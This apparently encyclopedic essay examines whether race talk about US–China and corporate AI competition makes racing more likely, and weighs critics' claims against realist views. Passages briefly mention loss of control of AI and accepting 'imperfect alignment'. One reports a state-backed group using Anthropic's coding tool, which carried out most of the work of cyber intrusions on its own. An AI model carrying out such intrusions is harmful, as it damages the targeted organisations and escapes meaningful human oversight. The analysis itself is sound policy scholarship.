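# Does Calling AI Development a Race Make It One? The Argument, and Safety Advocates' Own Use of Race Language

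## What is meant by an AI race and by race talk

The phrase "AI race" describes a contest to be first, or furthest ahead, in building powerful artificial intelligence. Politicians, executives and journalists use it mostly for competition between the United States and China, and sometimes for competition between the companies building the most capable systems. Since 2018, a group of researchers has argued that describing AI development this way helps create such a contest. A related criticism is aimed at people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe but have cited the race as a reason to build it, or to stop others from building it.

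Race language was common at a US Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, which the Commerce Committee called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the aim as examining how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked four technology executives how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if the United States copied Europe and required government approval of AI systems in advance. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, answered that it would be "disastrous". According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he explained that a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would use a better product from somewhere else. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing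 a European-style approval process, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, some policy was good, though he had grown more afraid of it going too far.

In his question, Cruz judged a safety rule only by its effect on the race. The answer also assumed, without anyone checking, that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down, and that the delay would do more harm than the rule might prevent. Both assumptions may be right. The Democrats at the hearing did not dispute that there was a race. Schatz said that "there is a race, but we need to understand what we're racing for", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning".

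People who use race talk can still support some rules, however. In October 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu, ruled out slowing AI development. Guthrie's reason was that "China's not going to stop". But both supported making developers keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

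### Races and finishing lines

Race talk, which critics also call race framing or the race narrative, describes AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. An actual race occurs when developers or states speed up, or accept more risk, because they expect a rival to get there first. By this definition, a company is racing if it drops a month of testing because a competitor is about to release, but not if it builds quickly because customers will pay for the product. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the narrative from the race in this way in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, while granting that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as the competition between research groups for scarce talent.

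"Getting there first" requires a finishing line, and people who talk about the race have different ones in mind. The most dramatic is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.) Even people trying to build AGI don't have a clear definition of it. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told senators that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and roughly defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

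Arriving first would matter most if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI magazine *Transformer*, this idea became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Coming second would be worth very little if all three beliefs were true.

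Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described a different kind of race at the 2025 hearing, one won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly. That is closer to ordinary competition for export markets. An early lead helps, and Smith thought it would be hard to overturn, but there is no point at which the other countries have lost for good. The two views can lead to opposite policies on computer chips. Someone who thinks that reaching AGI first decides everything will want to keep the best chips out of China, while someone who measures the race by market share may want to sell them there.

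### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The charge that race talk produces racing is based on the sociologist Robert K. Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false or unsettled when people first hold it but becomes true because they act on it. Merton (1948) illustrated the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a run on an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but its depositors begin to doubt it and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it.

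Merton built on the Thomas theorem, the idea that if people define a situation as real, it has real consequences. Wynn (2019), in *The Sociology Everyone Knows*, credits the theorem to W.I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas. It is a weaker claim than Merton's prophecy, which requires the belief to make itself true. For example, a false belief that China is racing could lead to wasted money or a cancelled research exchange without causing China to race.

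The sociologist Michael Biggs has set out the steps. In Biggs (2011), *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sequence runs as follows:

1. One party, X, comes to believe that another party, Y, fits some description, p.
2. The belief leads X to take an action, b.
3. That action makes Y fit the description.

For the AI case, let X be American officials, Y the Chinese government, and p "racing to build AGI". Then b might be a crash programme or a ban on selling chips. The test is whether China would have stayed out of the race if the officials had believed something different and acted on it. If China would have raced anyway, the officials' belief was correct but did not cause it to. The two cases look much the same to the people inside them, because in both the officials end up facing a China that is racing. Biggs makes this confusion part of his definition. In a bank run, for example, the depositors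 don't realise that their own panic is breaking the bank.

Biggs also relaxes Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start. He allows it to be "arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. In his example, police charge an unruly crowd, which then fights back, and it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. This looser definition is useful for AI because in 2017 there may have been no settled fact about whether China would race.

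A person can act on such a belief without being foolish. Biggs notes that when waiting is costly and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, it is rational to move before the evidence is in. An official who is unsure about China may reason that needless haste is cheaper than finding out too late. (Whether needless haste *is* cheap, when the thing in question is AI, is a large part of the dispute.)

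Research on bank runs is a reason not to assume too much about the power of race talk. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance, which suggest that runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. But there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's parable. The banks that failed already differed from the ones that survived. Race talk might similarly hurry governments and companies that were going to race anyway but have little effect on the rest.

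### Companies and countries

The race between companies and the race between the United States and China are different contests, and a claim about one may not be true of the other. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic could be hurrying because of each other while the Chinese government pursues something else. Or American companies could agree to slow down while the two governments kept racing through their armed forces. The remedies also differ, because Congress can set rules for every American company at once, so that none loses ground to another by testing for longer, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing.

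House Speaker Mike Johnson treated the two contests very differently in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. He told CNN "that's fine" if the companies wanted to slow down, but said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he repeated this position and added that the companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

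This position is somewhat odd, because Chinese developers would gain the same months whether American companies stopped by choice or by order. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as it starts to hurt them, and that a law is harder to undo. That is reasonable, but it is mostly a point about legislation and would apply to many laws unrelated to China.

Some speakers do not separate the contests. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Smith called AI a race that "no company or country can win by itself" in his written submission to the 2025 hearing, which leaves it unclear who is competing against whom.

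### Four claims about race talk

Critics say that race talk is false, self-serving, harmful, and a cause of racing, often all at once. Any of these charges might be right, but the evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece on the American progressive news site Common Dreams, makes two of the charges in its title and goes on to dismiss the "China threat" as a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular technology.

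To show that race talk is false, a critic has to specify the race and its finishing line, then examine the supposed rival's spending, chips and government plans. Transformer makes this case about China and AGI, arguing, for instance, that Beijing has not made the concerted move to centralise computing power that a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Forecasts can also be false, including the one behind Cruz's question, that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow American work. If those figures are right, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States could give up some speed without losing its lead. The estimate may be open to dispute,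 but it is the right kind of evidence for testing the forecast.

Whether race talk is self-serving depends on who gains from it, and on whether the same people spoke differently when their interests were different. Transformer gives several examples. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government. These examples don't settle whether China was a threat, since people who profit from a warning can still be right. The speakers may also be sincere. Biggs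 observes that the most convincing advocates of a belief are those who hold it, and that they can benefit from it without meaning to deceive anyone.

Race talk causes harm if it makes outcomes worse than they would otherwise have been. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a state bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill did not become law. Counting this as a harm of race talk would require showing that the China argument changed the result and that the bill would have made people safer. Race talk can also do harm without any response from a rival. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argued that a state that treats AI as a race may become worse at adopting it in ways that serve the common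 good.

The claim that race talk causes racing is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that somebody acted differently than they would have without the talk. Sociologists who study self-fulfilling prophecies can sometimes run an experiment, for example by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on the Chinese leadership, so the evidence about states has to come from the timing of decisions, records of why officials made them, and comparison with earlier rivalries.

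A statement can be true and still add to a race. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's executive order on AI. R1 was a capable model, so the first half of this was fair enough. It was also an argument for moving faster under fewer rules. (It cannot have caused the revocation, which Trump had already signed.)

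A statement can also be false and have no effect. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the official was right, there was no such project, and the claim did not persuade at least one of the people it was meant for.

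The first and last claims are also hard to reconcile unless they refer to different times. Transformer repeats Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race for decisive strategic advantage as a "dangerous fiction" and adds that the fiction could be self-fulfilling. That is possible, but the race would then be real. A critic can consistently hold that race talk was false in 2017 and had become true by 2026.

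### Who counts as a safety advocate

Safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Senators, investors and defence suppliers do much of the race talk, but they do not claim this as their main purpose. Safety advocates include campaigners, think tanks, and funders such as Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. They also include safety-minded companies, meaning AI developers whose founders set out to make advanced AI safe, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI in its early years. The magazine Transformer is connected to this group because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That probably makes its criticism of the funder's network more credible, since the criticism runs against the magazine's own interest.

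Founders are the difficult cases. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he supported licensing for some AI models. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that two years later, in the same building, he called prior approval disastrous. A critic will say that his opinions followed his company's interests. Altman explained that he had "learned more about how the world works". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns of AI's dangers and also wants allied democracies to build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips for it.

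Former laboratory staff who become investors raise the same difficulty. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called "Situational Awareness", in which he warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund of the same name that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

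It is better to define safety advocates by their stated purpose, and to treat their conduct as evidence of whether they mean it. If profiting from the race disqualified someone, then by definition no safety advocate could profit from it, and the criticism would be impossible to test.

### From 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Within months Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper on the risks of race rhetoric. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not prepared for the competition. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Aschenbrenner's essay and a similar one by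 Amodei followed in 2024. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that summer aimed for "global dominance". In September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace, Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, still gave China as the main argument against regulation. Six of the industry's chief executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By December the Democrats, who were about to retake Congress, were planning binding rules, though Trump regards AI as critical to global competition.

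## The case that race talk makes a race more likely

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished their paper in November 2017, when people talked about an AI race far less than they do now. It shared the best paper award at an AI ethics conference the following year. They worried that a race would lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict between countries more likely. They also treated the race narrative itself as a risk that could do damage before anyone had started racing.

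Holland Michel described this kind of damage in a 2023 paper for Chatham House. On this view, calling AI a race does little harm while officials are drafting a strategy, but causes trouble when they have to put ethical rules into practice. If gaining an advantage seems urgent enough, they may skip some of the rules. Or they may keep the rules only because good ethics will help their country get ahead, which gives them no reason to keep the ones that don't help.

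Winning a race could be dangerous too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A winner who had skimped on safety might also end up with a system that nobody controlled.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described these risks as potential, and they inferred their causal claim from the incentives that competitors face. They could hardly have shown more in 2017, because most of the policies that critics now blame on race talk came later.

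Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what AI researchers could do about the risks. Researchers had some leverage because companies were competing for a small number of them. The paper also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Later, Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* also called for a new narrative, on the view that talk of an arms race conceals more than it clarifies. Martha Lane Fox, a member of the House of Lords who contributed to a collection of essays against the race narrative from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, prefers a comparison with aviation. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she said that flying became so safe because the industry tests and reviews every new tool and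 learns from its mistakes. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, so her comparison allows for rivalry without treating safety work as lost time.

Safety advocates are in an awkward position because they can't warn against a race without describing one. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build and control it, and that technology firms benefit because investment rises and the case for regulating them weakens. The claim about how governments react is an assertion, but it is plausible, because a government that hears AI could end the world may conclude that AI is powerful enough to be worth having first.

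### How much race talk there is, and who does it

*Mainframes* (2020), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, searched popular media for what it called the AI Competition frame, and noted who used it and for what purpose. The people who most often used the frame to urge others to act came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments elsewhere. Such appeals and criticism of the frame were both more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis as well as news, than in Reuters news reports.

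CSET's follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), covered more than seven million LexisNexis articles published from 2012 to 2020. It found that the competition frame was more common than three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. However, more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were ordinary financial reports. CSET took this as a sign that policymakers might still be able to shape how the public talks about AI.

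So race talk was the most common way to dramatise AI, but most of the coverage did not dramatise it. This is weaker evidence against the critics than it may seem, because a speech to a Senate committee can matter more than a thousand articles about quarterly earnings, and a count of articles gives the speech no extra weight.

A rougher count, made in 2018 by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding and repeated in McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), tracks growth over time. Before 2016, a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results, and by 2018 it returned more than 50,000. Google's totals are unreliable, and people were also writing more about AI in general, but an increase that large probably reflects a real rise in use of the phrase. Neither count extends past 2020, so both miss the period after ChatGPT's release.

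In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) built software to find phrases such as "AI rivalry" and "technological supremacy" in public sources, so they could track whether governments and companies were becoming more cooperative or more competitive. They treated race talk as a symptom of competition, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared it was a cause, and a rise in such phrases would fit both views equally well.

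Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he circulated in May 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. He examined the origins of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to use it to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

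The "fiction" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's title is the account of what China is doing. He granted that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the assumptions behind such an advantage, which include that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. A reader could accept his whole argument, still believe that a decisive lead is possible, and so have a reason to worry about China even without good evidence that China is seeking one.

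CSET's finding about the technology sector, the Senate and the Pentagon fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion fairly well. The French and Russian officials' remarks fit it less well, but they were about AI competition in general, while he was writing about a narrower story that became prominent later.

Rendall and colleagues think that some people who promote the race story believe it and that others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, as "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes in detail. For example, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has a practice devoted to defence and other strategic industries, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This is evidence about motives, but it doesn't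 show whether anybody acted differently because of what he wrote.

### What the talk justifies

Race talk is used most visibly to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, dates this use to the mid-2010s. Industry representatives cited the Chinese threat to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, and a broad bill on AI accountability. AI Now argues that race talk protects companies from rules by making demands for accountability look like attacks on the national interest.

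The argument came up repeatedly when Congress was considering rules, which suggests that lobbyists found it useful. But they also had other arguments, money, and allies in Congress who already disliked regulation. AI Now's claim that race talk decided the outcome is an inference.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He means the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. His leading example is a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, part of a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2025. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Abiri also quotes OpenAI, which told the White House that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

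Abiri doesn't ask whether there is a race. He supposes that there is one and asks whether deregulation would help to win it, which requires three assumptions:

1. A country that gets ahead by dropping its rules will stay ahead.
2. The rules were slowing its developers down by a lot.
3. The extra speed makes the country safer overall, after allowing for the risks that the rules would have reduced.

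He rejects all of them. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he cites companies that say clear rules helped them develop products, and research on environmental regulation that found only small effects on competitiveness. Against the third, he argues that AI capabilities spread quickly, so a country that lets its companies build dangerous systems without safeguards will soon face others who have the same systems.

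A supporter of racing could also take the first point, the shrinking gap, as a reason for American companies to go faster. Abiri answers that a lead that disappears in months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. That seems right if going faster can't lengthen the lead. The answer would fail if a short lead at the right moment were decisive, as people who fear a decisive strategic advantage believe.

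Abiri shows that officials and companies cite the race to justify deregulation, and he infers that race talk helped cause it. Two points in his account count against giving race talk too much weight. First, Congress did not enact the ban on state laws, despite the warnings about China. Second, Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. If so, the same people would have wanted fewer rules even without a Chinese rival, and might have found another argument.

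Race talk can also make a known danger look acceptable. For example, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems, he said that military AI was going to be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI system is one that does not do quite what people intend.

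This is close to the definition of an actual race, because an official accepted more risk and his stated reason was that a rival might be faster. It is better evidence than anything about lobbying, because Hegseth was giving an order and explaining it. But it doesn't show where he got the belief. Race talk contributed to his decision if he got it from years of speeches and newspaper advertisements, but may have added nothing if he got it from intelligence reports on the Chinese military.

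The same reasoning could go much further. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and write that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Schmidt and Wang have themselves done a lot to spread race talk, Schmidt through his national commission and Wang through his advertisement to Trump. They evidently think they can warn of the race and also warn against running it recklessly. Critics doubt that an audience will keep the second warning in mind after hearing the first.

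Race talk has also accompanied demands for money. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to AI Now, companies had once cited China mainly to keep regulators away, but around the same time the government came to use the race to justify investment, subsidies and limits on what China could buy. AI Now calls this phase "AI arms race 2.0".

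European governments joined in. The European Commission announced a €20 billion initiative to build "gigafactories" for training very large models, each with a hundred thousand advanced chips. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced investment pledges of around €110 billion for French AI. Race talk may be adding competitors, since countries that were never in the contest between America and China are paying to take part. But several of these governments also want to depend less on American companies, which would be a reason to spend even if nobody had mentioned a race.

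Not all companies gain from the race framing, which complicates AI Now's account but also makes it more believable. Restrictions on chip exports, which the government defends on the same grounds as the subsidies, have closed a huge market to Nvidia, the leading chip designer, and left it deeply unhappy. Companies can encourage officials to think in terms of a race, but they cannot control which policies the officials choose.

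### Lost trust

To agree on limits to AI, two countries each need some confidence that the other will keep its word. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to destroy that confidence by making governments more secretive about their AI programmes and by making it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety research that both countries need.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, has the largest collection of claims on this subject. They reviewed 62 academic publications, none later than 2024, that used the term "AI cold war", along with reports from government agencies and think tanks. They trace the term to an October 2018 article in Wired. They argue that it has a stronger effect than "race" because people can race without being enemies, whereas "cold war" presents the other country as a threat to national security, which can justify exceptional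 measures.

The critics count the China Initiative as one such measure. This American programme ran from 2018 to 2022 and aimed to catch Chinese spies in research institutions. Its critics accused it of racial profiling. Chinese-American scientists, including AI researchers, reported so much fear and anxiety that some considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants. Writers in the review argue that such a hostile climate reduces joint research, slows the exchange of knowledge and talent, and makes cooperation on AI rules less likely.

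The China Initiative began in the same year that "AI cold war" first appeared, so the phrase can't have done much to cause it. Both more likely grew out of US-China relations that were already getting worse. There were also practical reasons for suspicion, since China has a declared policy of using civilian research for military purposes, and members of Congress heard at a 2019 hearing that academic collaboration could help China's armed forces. He and Heeks report the literature's causal claims without testing them, including the gravest, that talk of an AI cold war could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and end in a real war.

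McInerney offers a different explanation of how trust is lost. As a research fellow at AI Now in 2022 and 2023, she set up daily alerts for news on AI competition between America and China and studied the language of the coverage, mostly in American media. She found that writers often presented the contest as one between Eastern and Western civilisations with incompatible natures. They described Chinese competitors as devious and brutal, much as American writers had described the Japanese in the 1980s, when Americans feared competition from Japan's car industry. They also treated Chinese people living in the United States as extensions of the Chinese state.

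This matters for the wider argument because it implies that negotiation is futile. Two governments whose interests conflict can look for a bargain, but if the other side is untrustworthy by nature, racing is the only option left. McInerney draws this conclusion from close reading. She did not measure how the coverage affected readers or officials, and she says she did not trace in detail how race talk shapes politics in China. She documents the imagery well with examples, but its effect on policy is an inference.

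### How a rival might respond

Everything described so far could happen while China carried on as before. For the prophecy to fulfil itself, China has to respond by racing.

According to a 2019 article in Foreign Affairs, the real danger for each country is less that it will fall behind than that the perception of a race will lead all countries to rush out unsafe systems. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, but that it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold".

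The self-fulfilling argument depends heavily on that sentence, but the paper merely asserts it, and its only direct support is a footnote to an essay by Grace Werner in the magazine Palladium. The rest of the paper does give a reason to take the claim seriously. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. A government in that position has to rely more on other signs of what its rival intends, and public statements by the rival's leaders are among the easiest to collect. When Trump declares that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a Chinese official could reasonably infer that the Americans believe second place is worthless and will behave accordingly.

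Race talk might lead to preventive war as well as a faster programme. Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. America and China could already fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still looks harmless. They also think preventive war is less likely because many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same scepticism should make officials in Beijing less likely to panic about American speeches on the subject, although Rendall and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

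The United States also sends mixed signals through its actions. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to do that. Chinese officials therefore have to decide whether to believe American leaders' statements about the race or their actions on chips.

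The closest thing to evidence from the Chinese side is in work that He and Heeks review. Zeng argued in 2022 that China's central government presents AI as a matter of national security in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Others see this as partly a reaction to the United States, which had begun to treat AI the same way, and warn that each country is now reinforcing the other's approach. If they are right, the feedback loop that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared has already begun. But the need to mobilise local governments is a domestic reason to talk about security, and the review contains no test that would separate its effect from a reaction to the United States.

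Another difficulty is that China may be reacting to American policy rather than to race talk. Chinese officials accuse the United States of a "cold war mentality" and promise to resist containment, but they are objecting to particular policies that cut Chinese firms off from technology, supply chains and investment. A Chinese leader who speeds up AI development because American chips are no longer for sale would have the same reason to do so if no American had ever used the word "race". Critics can answer that race talk helped to produce the policy. Their argument then depends on whether officials in Washington would have restricted the chips anyway because of what the Chinese military might do with them.

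## The case that the race is real whatever it is called

Some scholars of international relations, known as realists, would expect Washington to have restricted the chips whatever anyone called the contest. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that each state has to protect itself because no higher authority protects states from one another. He thinks the best way for a state to do so is to gain as much power as it can. Mearsheimer (2026) used this reasoning in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* to explain 226 years of competition between great powers. A summary of the article in the magazine India's World quotes his claim that states in this position "have no choice but to compete".

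In realist theory, what states say has little effect on their rivalry. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Mearsheimer named population and wealth as the two building blocks of power. Chau and Wang (2023), in *This is an issue that makes me very nervous*, asked him whether the United States and China could work together on problems such as climate change. He replied that their security competition would go on "regardless of what they say to each other". He meant that a friendly summit wouldn't calm it, but if he is right, hostile speeches probably didn't start it either. He was discussing the rivalry in general, but Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied the same kind of theory to AI.

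### Competing without being told to

Companies have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to speeches about China. They compete for the same customers, investors, and engineers. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks two "barely controlled" races are under way, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues that no government meaningfully regulates either race, so the only limits are financial and physical. These include electricity, advanced chips, and a supply of elite engineers and data scientists that he puts in the hundreds. According to *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the big technology firms spent far more on AI infrastructure in 2025 than most countries budget for national security.

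In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the race metaphor but give good examples of this competition. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how the Chinese company had built it. Meta's engineers were reacting to a product, and they would have had the same reason to hurry if no politician had ever mentioned a race. However, the war rooms don't show that Meta accepted more danger, and companies in many industries take apart their competitors' products.

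States have wanted better technology than their neighbours for much longer. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) gives examples from the Assyrians, who expanded their influence after mastering ironwork, to industrial Britain, whose steam engines and looms helped to spread its law and language. Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, finds that large technological advantages have tended to come before dominance. A government that knows this history has reason to take an interest in AI whether or not anyone calls its development a race.

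AI also has military and intelligence uses that anyone can observe. Ferguson points to the war in Ukraine, where AI has made drones more lethal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets, and the tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. About four of the intrusions succeeded. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, the Anthropic model behind the tool, largely wrote this part of their paper.)

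Such uses don't necessarily amount to an arms race. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes up roughly one percent of the American defence budget. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which armed forces try to start using the technology before their rivals do. A realist could accept this description, because armed forces would still be competing, and private companies pay for most of the development anyway.

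Dodge and Hochberg think the greater danger is failing to see the rivalry. They borrow the strategist Colin Gray's idea that technology races are about politics. They think the American and Chinese governments want incompatible world orders, and that changing the vocabulary would not change those aims. Their example is the 1930s, when other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its armed forces but lacked the will to enforce them. The democracies failed to arm sufficiently even after Hitler became open about his intentions. Dodge and Hochberg warn that a country that refuses to say it is in a contest may be similarly unprepared.

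The German example shows that one side's restraint doesn't guarantee the other's. It is most useful to someone who already believes that China's aims resemble Germany's. It is also about armaments and enforcement, so it is a stronger argument against neglecting defence than against using calmer language. A government could stop using the word "race" and still fund its cyber defences.

Conversely, a government can loudly declare a race while paying little attention to its rival. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" in its title, the Trump administration declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared winning this race to winning the space race and called victory "imperative". *White House Releases Artificial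 Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

Dodge and Hochberg complain that the plan lacks a geopolitical perspective. By their count, it mentions China twice, neither time in connection with Beijing's political goals. A critic of race talk could use the same count to argue that the race was mainly a reason to remove regulations at home. Either way, the amount of race talk in a government document is a poor measure of how seriously the government takes its rival.

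### Which comes first

Realists argue that rivalry causes race talk. Officials see a competitor gaining on them and say so. If this is right, finding more race talk when competition is fiercer doesn't show that the talk made it fiercer.

Mearsheimer's history suggests that China's rise could have caused both the hostility between the United States and China and the talk of an AI race, which would explain why the two grew together. He told Chau and Wang that the countries got along well from 1990 until around 2017, although one was communist and the other a liberal democracy throughout. In his account, the balance of power changed because by about 2017 China had turned its wealth into enough military strength to count as a great power. Fears of an AI race took hold in Washington that same year.

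China's rise took decades, though, while the phrase "AI arms race" went from hundreds of search results to tens of thousands in about two years. The balance of power alone can't explain that jump. The AI plan that Beijing published in 2017 is a more likely trigger, which also fits the realist argument because the plan was a rival's action. But Americans still had to interpret the plan, and many chose to read its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a challenge when they could have read it as industrial policy.

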